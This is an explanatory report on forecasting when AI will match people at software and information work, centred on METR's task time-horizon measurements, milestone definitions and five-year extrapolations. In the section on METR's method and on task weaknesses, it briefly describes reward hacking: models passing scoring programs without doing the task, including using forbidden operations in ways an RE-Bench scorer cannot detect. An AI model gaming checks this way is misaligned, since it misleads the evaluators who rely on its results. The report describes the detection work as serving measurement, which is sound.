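# Extrapolating AI progress five years ahead: when machines might match people in software and information work, and why forecasts differ so much

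## What is being forecast, and what counts as matching people?

AI capability forecasters estimate when AI systems will be able to do a given kind of work. They focus mostly on software development, because AI has improved quickly there and because a machine that can write code for AI companies can also speed up the development of its successors. They then ask how far the same progress will extend to other information work, meaning work done mainly at a computer, such as accounting, legal research and editing. Published dates for machines matching people range from 2027 into the next century. Part of that range comes from disagreement about how fast AI is improving. The rest comes from the fact that "matching people" has at least half a dozen meanings, and an AI could satisfy one of them years before another.

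### Models, agents and what drives progress

The forecasts concern neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers instead of rules a programmer wrote. Developers set those numbers by training. They have the network predict enormous amounts of text, then give it problems to solve and adjust the numbers to make whatever led to good answers more likely. The problem-solving stage is called reinforcement learning. It works best on verifiable tasks, where a computer can check success quickly and automatically. The standard example is writing code that must pass tests. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date.

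An agent is a model with tools, such as a web browser or a terminal for running commands, and permission to take many steps towards a goal. This makes a large difference for software work. A model alone can write a function when asked, while an agent can open the project, find the fault, change several files, run the tests and try again when they fail.

Researchers compare models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A score of 70% on a benchmark is hard to interpret unless one knows the tasks well, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, proposed a more intuitive unit in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). The unit is the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take an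 expert five hours. (The model itself may finish in twenty minutes.)

Developers improve models mainly in three ways. They use more computation by running more chips for longer, they find algorithms that get the same result from less computation, and they collect or manufacture more data, including practice problems for reinforcement learning. Forecasters often combine computation and algorithms into one quantity, effective compute. If a new method reaches last year's result with half the computation, effective compute has doubled, even with the same chips. Data is harder to include in this quantity. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative model from the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, data is assumed to improve in proportion to algorithms. Eli Lifland, one of the group's forecasters, suspects that modelling data properly would make the forecast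 dates somewhat later.

### Doubling times, and why a forecast is a spread

A quantity grows exponentially when it doubles at regular intervals, and the length of the interval is its doubling time. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the best model METR had measured as of January 2026 had a time horizon of about five hours on software tasks, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. Two doublings would turn five hours into twenty, so that trend pointed to somewhat under twenty hours at the end of the year.

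Small differences in doubling time compound. Doubling every six months gives fourfold growth in a year, and doubling every four months gives eightfold growth, a twofold difference. Over five years, the two rates give 1,024-fold and 32,768-fold growth, a 32-fold difference.

That sensitivity is one reason careful forecasters give a spread of probabilities. Cotra suspected that recent doublings had been faster than the long-run trend, and gave a median of 24 hours for the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15 hours and a one-in-five chance of more than 40. Seven weeks later, Cotra already thought those numbers were much too conservative. METR had estimated about 12 hours for a newer model, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so even the current value was uncertain by a factor of twelve.

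Forecasts of a date are usually lopsided, because there is a limit to how early an event can happen but not to how late. In December 2025, Lifland gave the automation of coding a 10% chance of happening by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032, and a 10% chance of happening in 2085 or later. The 50% date is the median, which is the number that tends to appear in headlines. A median of mid-2032 does not mean that nothing will happen until then, since the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to happen before that date as after it. Lifland has since moved the median earlier.

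### The milestones, from least to most demanding

The goal is best known as artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which roughly means an AI that can do almost everything. People define it so differently that the AI Futures Project largely abandoned the term and wrote narrower definitions. OpenAI has set two targets of its own, and academic surveys use other wordings. These definitions and targets fall into a rough order.

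OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a **research intern** as "a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. By its own measurements, the company reached this goal by September 2026. The definition covers only "well-defined" tasks done under human "direction", so a person still states the problem and judges the answer.

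The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the **Automated Coder** milestone as the point where an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. More exactly, the AI working alone must be as productive as the company's human coders working without AI, while using no more than 5% of the company's computing power. Because this compares AI alone with people alone, people might still add something to an Automated Coder's work, and a company that had one might keep all its engineers. The definition also doesn't specify who decides what code to write.

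Older forecasts used a harder target. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defined a "superhuman coder" as a system whose agents each complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget. A superhuman-coder date from 2025 and an Automated Coder date from 2026 therefore refer to different events.

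OpenAI's next goal is an **automated AI researcher**, with a target of March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions, and OpenAI says it would work under human supervision. The goal is hard to rank because OpenAI has given no measurable threshold for it. Choosing questions is more than an Automated Coder has to do, but OpenAI's wording doesn't require the system to be able to replace an entire coding staff.

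**Superhuman AI Researcher.** *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this milestone as the point when a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The system must qualify as an Automated Coder and also have what the field calls research taste, which is skill at setting directions, picking experiments and learning from their results. Under the exact definition, its taste must match what the company would have if all its researchers were as skilled as its best one, while using 1% of the company's computing power. Forecasters care about this narrow milestone because such a system could do the research that produces a better one. They disagree about how quickly that loop would run. Simulations with the AI Futures Model range from superintelligence within months to an acceleration that fades until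 more computing power is available.

**Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)** equals or beats the leading human experts at almost every kind of mental work. The AI Futures Project's test is whether the system, if placed in the present day with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any 10% of them using half of the country's AI computing power. The test excludes in-person work such as nursing and plumbing.

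**Automation of whole occupations.** The widest definitions include physical work. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median answers were 2047 for "unaided machines outperforming humans in every possible task" and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to fill every occupation, yet the respondents put full automation 69 years later. The most likely explanation is that few of them had worked out a consistent view. Respondents also gave very different answers depending on whether they were given a year and asked for a probability or given a probability and asked for a year.

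### One engineer's week

A single job can show how an AI could meet one of these definitions and fail the next. OpenAI sorts its research work into six phases defined by the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. An engineer at an AI company whose training runs keep crashing might go through all six in a week. On Monday she decides that the crashes matter more than a slow data pipeline. On Tuesday she writes a plan for a fix. She spends Wednesday and Thursday writing and testing the code, then launches a trial run overnight. On Friday she works out why the run was slower than expected and persuades two other teams to adopt the change.

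If an agent receives a plan on Tuesday and returns working code by Thursday, after two human corrections, it has done well enough for a research intern. OpenAI found a similar pattern among its own staff. More than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the preceding six months had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote.

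It is not good enough for an Automated Coder, because the two corrections were coding work, and a company without engineers would have nobody to make them. The level of reliability required makes a large difference. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted that by the end of 2026 AIs would succeed half the time on easily checked software tasks that would take people years or even decades, but that the tasks they could do with 90% reliability would be more like hours or days long.

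Suppose a later agent needs no corrections, even in old code that nobody documented. The company could do without her on Wednesday and Thursday, and if the same held for all its coders, it would have an Automated Coder. She would still have to decide on Monday which problem to work on, and if she chose badly, the week would be wasted even if the code were flawless. A Superhuman AI Researcher would have to make such research choices at least as well as the best person at the company, but it could still be hopeless at negotiating contracts. TED-AI is the first of these milestones that also requires skill at negotiation.

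### Being able, being cheaper and being used

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, complains that people who discuss timelines are often talking about different events. He distinguishes the development of a system with some capability from its impact on the physical world and from the point when people are no longer involved in AI research. For ordinary software work, cost matters too, because an AI may be able to do a task and still cost more than the person who does it now.

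Developers charge for models by the token, a fragment of a word. Anthropic's newest models cost $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, but agents use so many tokens that the bills can be large. By mid-August 2026, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices outside customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, those rates come to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million. The lower sum is a good salary in most countries, and the higher one makes sense only if the agents produce a great deal. The AI Futures Project therefore writes computing budgets into its milestones, because otherwise a system could count as matching an engineer even if it cost more than any employer would pay.

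Adoption takes time even where conditions are ideal. OpenAI's researchers have early access to the models and strong incentives to use them, yet at the start of 2026 the median researcher made only modest use of coding agents. Until June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for each human workday. An insurer or a hospital would have more to settle before it used agents that much, such as who is liable for a mistake and which records an agent may open.

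Heavy use of AI is also weak evidence that it saves labour. Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's public coding tool, and had AI judges estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimates added up to more than 24 hours on 8% of the contributors' working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since engineers without AI would have built less, or built something else.

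Many of the published dates also assume that nobody deliberately holds development back. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its forecasts assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. It admitted that it had been unclear about this, and that some of its authors had been assuming the opposite of what its documentation implied. Its November forecasts likewise assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. If governments or companies did hold development back, a missed date would not show that the forecast had been wrong.

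### What the best models can do in software in December 2026

On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model helped the company's engineers complete software migrations (moving a large program to a new language or platform) that would otherwise have been infeasible. It also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it so that a computer can check every step. The model improves on cheaper ones mainly on work of this size. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds it no better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes and recommends it for tasks that are difficult, complex or long.

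METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above its predecessor on verifiable tasks. It based this mainly on a contest to speed up the training of a small language model, and partly on reports from Anthropic's staff. METR was uncertain, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development. So the best public models are past OpenAI's research intern, at least by OpenAI's measure, and probably short of a Superhuman AI Researcher. How they compare with the Automated Coder is less clear, because success on automatically checked tasks does not show how well they would manage a whole company's code without engineers.

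Models are weaker where no such check exists. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest survey of public models, included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to use, and the researchers found none of the designs useful.

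## How is the length of task an AI can complete measured?

The time horizon has become the usual starting point for forecasting when software work will be automated. To calculate it, METR records how often an AI succeeds at a set of tasks and how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve to these data to get a single number. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes the method in full. It is the revised version of the paper that introduced the time horizon in March 2025, and METR has changed the set of tasks twice since then.

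### Tasks, timed people and repeated runs

The original suite had 170 tasks. Of these, 97 came from HCAST, a collection of problems in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning that take people from a minute to 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems, and are all eight hours long. The remaining 66 are single steps that take a person between one and 30 seconds. METR wrote them to measure models from before 2023, which failed at nearly all longer tasks.

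A three-second task is to identify which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. A 56-minute task is to infer from samples how data is converted from one format to another, then write a script that does the conversion. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast by writing code for a graphics processor. Every task comes with written instructions and a program that scores the result.

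METR then pays professionals to do the tasks and times them. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and work in the same software environment as the AI agents. They earn bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than other people, and METR records their screens to prevent cheating. The paper used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total.

METR sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. If one expert takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours (the square root of one times four), while the ordinary average is two and a half. In a 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, wrote that ordinary averages would make the times about 25% longer across the whole suite. Where METR has no usable human times, the length is an estimate. RE-Bench instead gives everyone eight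 hours and sets the pass mark at the average score people reach in about that time.

METR then combines the model with a scaffold, the software that turns it into an agent. Staff first try the model on a small practice set, choose a scaffold that suits it and fix any faults unrelated to its ability. They then run each task several times independently, because the same model may pass once and fail the next time. Each run ends in a pass or a fail. The paper used eight runs per task, but METR's page of published measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, gives the number as six.

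A model can sometimes pass by satisfying the scoring program without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for this with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review each suspicious run before its final score goes into the analysis. In theory the roughly 1,000 runs take about a day, but with restarts, repairs and reviews the process usually takes at least a week or two.

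### From passes and failures to a horizon

METR assumes that an AI's chance of success falls along an S-shaped curve, called a logistic curve, as tasks get longer:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

Here *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a human. METR fits *h* and *β* separately for each AI. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope *β* determines how quickly *p* falls around that point. Because the formula uses the logarithm of human time, going from five minutes to ten is as large a step as going from five hours to ten.

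A computer searches for the values of *h* and *β* that make the observed passes and failures most probable. Many tasks are variants of one another, so METR groups them into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

The same formula, solved for *t*, gives the horizon at any other success rate:

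$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose *h* is 12 hours and *β* is 0.6, which is close to METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic in February 2026. For a three-hour task, ln 12 − ln 3 is 1.386. Multiplying by 0.6 gives 0.832, which the first formula converts to a 70% chance of success. For a 48-hour task, the difference is −1.386 and the chance is 30%. The second formula gives the 80% horizon when *p* is 0.8. The bracket is then 1/4, and raising it to the power 1/0.6 gives 0.099. Multiplying that by 12 hours gives an 80% horizon of about 71 minutes, compared with 12 hours for the 50% horizon.

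That tenfold gap is unusually wide. In the original paper, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A likely reason is the way the logistic curve handles failures on short tasks, which Alexander Barry examined in a research note for METR (2026). The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail them. A few such failures flatten the fitted curve, which then extends further into long tasks, where there are few data points to constrain it. When Barry changed Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

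To get a confidence interval, METR randomly resamples its task families, tasks and runs, allowing repeats, and refits the curve to each sample. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. To estimate the trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Errors in the horizons tend to be shared, since a sample with many easy tasks makes every model look better, so METR is more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon.

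### The measurements from 2025 to November 2026

When METR first published the method, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of just under an hour. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds. The revised paper adds OpenAI's o3, at about 110 minutes, and finds that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019 (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240). It notes that o3 was above the long-run trend line, a hint that progress had already sped up.

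In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. On the new suite, the doubling time since 2023 was 131 days, or 4.3 months, with an interval of 107 to 161 days. This is consistent with the seven-month figure, which covers a longer period. With the older models included, the doubling time was still about 196 days. The choice of tasks made some difference, since the old suite gave 165 days for the period from 2023.

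The table below gives the new suite's values for some leading models. The first five rows are from January, and the last is the Opus 4.6 measurement that Cotra discussed in March.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 hour 46 minutes |
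| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours 1 minute | 1 hour 14 minutes to 3 hours 21 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 1 hour 57 minutes to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 2 hours 50 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The January values are slightly out of date. On March 3, METR corrected its fitting procedure, which had mistakenly penalized steep curves and made every fit a little too flat. METR reports that the correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less.

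By then the suite had few tasks that were hard enough for the newest models. No task was longer than 30 hours, and when a model passes most of the long tasks, there is almost no data for estimating the length at which its success rate would drop to half. METR measured GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in April. On May 8 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the current tasks.

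Kinniment and colleagues published the next version on November 20, in a post whose title ends "and are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, they added tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones, along with more open-ended ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays the main results from The Information: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, which is still inside January's interval of 107 to 161. The new figure is therefore compatible with a trend that has been steady since 2023, and it is weak evidence that progress sped up during 2026. (Some press accounts say that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. That is close to January's figure for the period since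 2023, not to the seven months of the first paper.)

### Weaknesses in the human times

METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates, which matter most for the newest models because the longest tasks are the ones those models sometimes fail.

Both the human times and the estimates are noisy. Barry's analysis for METR suggests that 80% of individual human times are within about a factor of three of the task's true length, and that 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four. This noise doesn't simply average out, because the tasks that look longest are disproportionately those whose times came out too high. The suite's figures for its longest tasks are therefore probably too high, which also inflates the horizons of the best models. One rough correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes.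 Barry warns against taking that figure too seriously, because the method adds noise to the data and then extrapolates backwards to zero noise.

Another bias works in the opposite direction. METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length, and on the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. If slower people tend to give up, the times of those who finish will be too short. METR leaves the failures out because some contractors lacked the right expertise, and the payment scheme rewarded them for guessing quickly or moving on to an easier task. But the effect can be large. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for their human experts in the same way as for the models and got only about 1.5 hours, which they consider artificially low. METR was paying the experts for up to eight hours per task.

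ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried these uncertainties through the whole calculation. Counting failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. This is because if every task really took twice as long as METR thinks, every horizon would double, and the line would shift upwards without becoming steeper.

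The argument fails if the error grows or shrinks with the length of the task. Tom Cunningham of METR has pointed out that a consistent error in the estimated lengths of long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025, and ErnestScribbler similarly worries that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark with its own time estimates, suggests how large the effect could be. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to it and found a doubling time of about 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024's models on the researchers' own tasks. They suspect that the benchmark's annotators underestimated how long tasks take, especially the easiest ones, which would make weak models look weaker and the trend steeper.

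The measured length of a task also depends on who is timed. METR's contractors have the right skills but have never seen the project before, so they lack what METR calls context. To measure how much this slows them down, METR gave contractors some real problems from its own code. They took five to 18 times as long as the people who maintain that code. In one case a maintainer needed five minutes and a contractor needed 81. The AI agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, but less often than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore recommends reading a "two-hour task" as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. How far that carries over to an experienced employee's work depends on much more than speed.

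### Weaknesses in the tasks and the scoring

Barry considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, larger than any choice about the curve. About 230 tasks have to cover lengths from one second to 30 hours, so any given range may contain very few. The pseudonymous shash42, in *How to game the METR plot* (2025), counted only 14 tasks in the original suite that were between one and four hours long. Almost all of the frontier's progress in 2025 took place in that range, so the apparent ranking of the leading models depended on a handful of tasks.

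Changing the task suite confirmed how sensitive the estimates are to the choice of tasks. When METR replaced its original suite with Time Horizon 1.1, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of one GPT-4 version fell by 57%. The trend became steeper because the horizons of strong models rose while those of weak models fell. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and it considers the new suite better.

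Most of METR's tasks are secret, but about 15% are public, and a developer could train on them. Removing the public tasks changes most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop comes from RE-Bench, where Opus 4.6 passed 86% to 100% of its runs on four problems that Opus 4.5 had passed at most half the time. This raises the suspicion that Opus 4.6 was trained on the public tasks, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them, and the model is also unusually good at other optimisation problems of the same type. Barry thinks that a few tasks suited the model, and that the suite is small enough for a few tasks to change the result this much.

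False passes on long tasks are a further problem because there are few other long tasks to outweigh them. When METR prepared Time Horizon 1.1, it removed 15 of the original tasks and revised another 53, together two fifths of the suite, generally because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to cheat on, or the scoring program contained errors. Automatic checks still miss some cheating. One RE-Bench problem forbids certain operations, and models sometimes use them in a roundabout way that the scoring program can't detect, although the RE-Bench paper concludes that this had no meaningful effect on its results.

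### The October 2026 re-analysis

METR's formula assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested that assumption on METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AIs. The two statisticians, from the University of California, Berkeley, replaced the straight line with a flexible curve that can rise quickly in some places and slowly in others, as long as it never falls. All the AIs share the same curve:

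$$\ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success, *α* is the AI's ability, and *f* converts human time into difficulty. If *f* is a straight line, this is METR's model with one slope for all the AIs. A second version also gives each task its own difficulty, so two tasks of the same length can differ.

The fitted curve is close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between two and 30 minutes. In METR's suite, a 30-minute task is barely harder for an AI than a two-minute one. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, even though both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart.

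To test whether the extra flexibility helped, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly fitted each model with some of the task families left out, then used it to predict the missing results. Their two models beat the straight-line version on all 12 of their measures of accuracy. Much of the improvement came from GPT-4-era AIs, which had horizons between two and 15 minutes. The two models also moved some of those horizons outside METR's published intervals. For the strongest AIs, the models nearly agree, so the flat stretch barely changes the recent values.

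The re-analysis also casts doubt on how much the repeated runs contribute. If each run were an independent trial at the success rate the straight-line model predicts, the AI should have passed every run or failed every run in about 60% of the sets. It did so in 83%. Because running an AI on the same task again mostly gives the same result, the only good remedy for a small suite is to add more tasks.

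Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They found that their estimates of ability (*α*), once rescaled, follow METR's published horizons almost perfectly, more closely than their own horizons do. METR's chart may therefore be a very good record of how coding ability has grown, while its labels in human hours are less trustworthy. They warn that difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line for tasks longer than those METR has tested. If there is another stretch where difficulty barely rises, say between a week and a month, AIs could cross it quickly without becoming much more capable, while a steep stretch would make steady progress look like a slowdown.

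### METR's answers to common misreadings

The hours in a 12-hour horizon are the time a human expert would need for the task, not, as many people think, the time an AI can work alone. Repeating a short task doesn't make it a long one. According to METR, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier faults.

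An AI can be much more likely to complete some tasks than others, even when they are all about as long as its 50% horizon. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, when the model's horizon was then 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-5 always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Employers cannot safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon either. Kwa points out in a note for METR that some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, and that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work people can delegate. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix.

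People often ask METR for a 99% horizon, which would be more useful for such decisions. One can easily be computed from the formula (about 20 seconds for the Opus 4.6 example above), but the result means very little. Kwa estimates that a proper measurement would need around 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, more than Time Horizon 1.1 contains in total. Almost none of the tasks could be broken, because if 2% were, no AI could score above 98% and every 99% horizon would be zero.

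Kwa also considers the estimates imprecise. When METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on the original suite, Kwa had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and saw little point in asking whether a new model was 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best. METR's list is also incomplete. The version that carried the 16-hour warning had no horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5.

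The definition of a time horizon becomes unclear when it reaches months or years. People who work on one project for three years talk to managers and colleagues throughout, whereas METR's original tasks and those of Time Horizon 1.1 involve no interaction with other people. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI does as well as an employee who gets the usual feedback, or that it needs no feedback. Kwa says those tasks can't be used to determine which.

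## What follows if the task-length trend continues for five years?

Tasks that take a person months or years are hard to define, let alone time, but AI systems will soon have horizons of that length if the trend METR reported in November continues. Working out when takes one formula:

$$\text{time to threshold} = \text{doubling time} \times \log_2\left(\frac{\text{target horizon}}{\text{present horizon}}\right)$$

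By Faisal's account of METR's results, the best models now have a horizon of about a working week, or 40 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 50 times as long, so reaching it takes log₂(50) ≈ 5.64 doublings. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, that would take 20 months, until around July 2028. At seven months per doubling, the average from 2019 to early 2025, it would take 39.5 months, until early 2030.

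If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will double 16.7 times in the five years to November 2031. That multiplies it by about 104,000, from 40 hours to 4.2 million hours, or roughly 2,000 work-years. If it doubles every seven months, it will double only 8.6 times, which multiplies it by 380, to 7.6 work-years. Roughly halving the doubling time therefore makes the final horizon about 270 times longer.

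Recent data fit the faster rate better. Even if task length doubled every 161 days, the slow end of METR's January interval for the period since 2023, it would reach a work-year by about May 2029. The seven-month doubling time would apply if progress slowed to its older pace, which might happen if computing power or money ran short.

A horizon of 2,000 work-years is hard to interpret. A physicist commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog estimated that a software engineer spends perhaps ten years of a 40-year career on software engineering itself. On that estimate, 2,000 work-years is 200 careers' worth of software engineering, all spent on a single task that nobody can split into independent parts. No one could time people on such a task, so the figure means little more than that the horizon would be longer than anything METR could test.

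### How much the starting value matters

The 40-hour starting horizon is uncertain, not least because most of the human times in METR's new suite are estimates. But an error in it only shifts the dates by a fixed number of months. If the true horizon is 20 hours, every date moves back by one doubling time. ErnestScribbler found a factor of 2.3 for a systematic error in the human times. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the dates by a little over four months at the fast rate and a little over eight at the slow one.

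Requiring higher reliability makes the projected dates later. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) reports that the longest horizon in METR's old series was 17.4 hours at 50% success, and that the same model's horizon was 3.1 hours at 80%. (The first figure is above 16 hours, the limit of what METR considers reliable.) If that ratio still holds, today's 80% horizon is about seven hours. The 80% horizon would then reach a work-year in April 2029 at the fast rate and August 2031 at the slow one.

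A much lower starting value is also defensible. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task horizons estimated from METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about AI on their own employees' work. At 80% success, the chart-based estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. If horizons on real work grew as fast as those on the benchmark, they would be 18 or 19 months behind at the fast rate and about three years behind at the slow one. If they are growing much more slowly, as Naam argues, the lag would keep widening and the formula would need a separate doubling time for real work. The OpenAI data Naam uses to measure that growth cover only June to October.

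### Putting error bars on the dates

Malo and colleagues extrapolated METR's older series to estimate when organisations might build software instead of buying it. They fitted METR's kind of trend line once to models since 2023 and once to models since 2019, leaving out any model above 16 hours. To estimate how uncertain the resulting dates were, they drew a random sample from the list of models, refitted the line and noted when it crossed each threshold. They repeated this 10,000 times and reported the range containing the middle 90% of the dates.

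At 50% success, the recent trend would reach a work-week (40 hours) around December 2026 and a work-month (167 hours) around September 2027, with a range of April 2027 to February 2028 for the work-month. The longer trend would reach them in November 2027 and November 2028. At 80% success, the recent trend would reach a work-month in September 2028 and a work-year in January 2030, and the longer trend would reach them in August 2030 and August 2032.

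METR's November results suggest that the first of those dates was about right. This supports the recent trend, but only modestly, because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

The ranges are too narrow. Resampling the models shows how much the date depends on which models are included, but every model was tested on the same tasks. If those tasks are mistimed, or easier for AI than other work of the same length, all the horizons are wrong together and resampling cannot detect it. ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 would move the work-month date by about five months in either direction, which is as far as the published range extends. The data also stop with models released in April 2026.

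When Malo and colleagues fitted the trend line only to models released before February 2025, all eight later frontier models exceeded it, and the median horizon was 3.6 times the prediction. The slope had changed, so an uncertainty range around the old line would have been centred too low. The published ranges could be wrong in the same way, because they also assume that the line stays straight.

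### What happens if the curve bends

Suppose the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after that takes 10% less time than the one before: 3.24 months, then 2.92, and so on. The time for *n* doublings is

$$3.6 \times \frac{1 - 0.9^n}{1 - 0.9}$$

As *n* grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 36 months. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into three years, and the horizon becomes infinite in November 2029. If each doubling instead takes 10% longer than the one before, the total grows without limit, and the curve falls further and further below the exponential.

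| Doubling time | Work-year reached | Horizon in Nov 2027 | Horizon in Nov 2028 | Horizon in Nov 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months, then 10% shorter each time | March 2028 | 580 hours | 28 work-years | infinite since 2029 |
| 3.6 months throughout | July 2028 | 400 hours | 2 work-years | 2,000 work-years |
| 3.6 months, then 10% longer each time | end of 2028 | 320 hours | 0.8 work-years | 25 work-years |
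| 7 months throughout | early 2030 | 130 hours | 0.2 work-years | 7.6 work-years |

The shape of the curve makes little difference for nearby targets. The first three curves all reach a task length of one work-year in 2028, within ten months of one another, but by 2031 their projections are very different.

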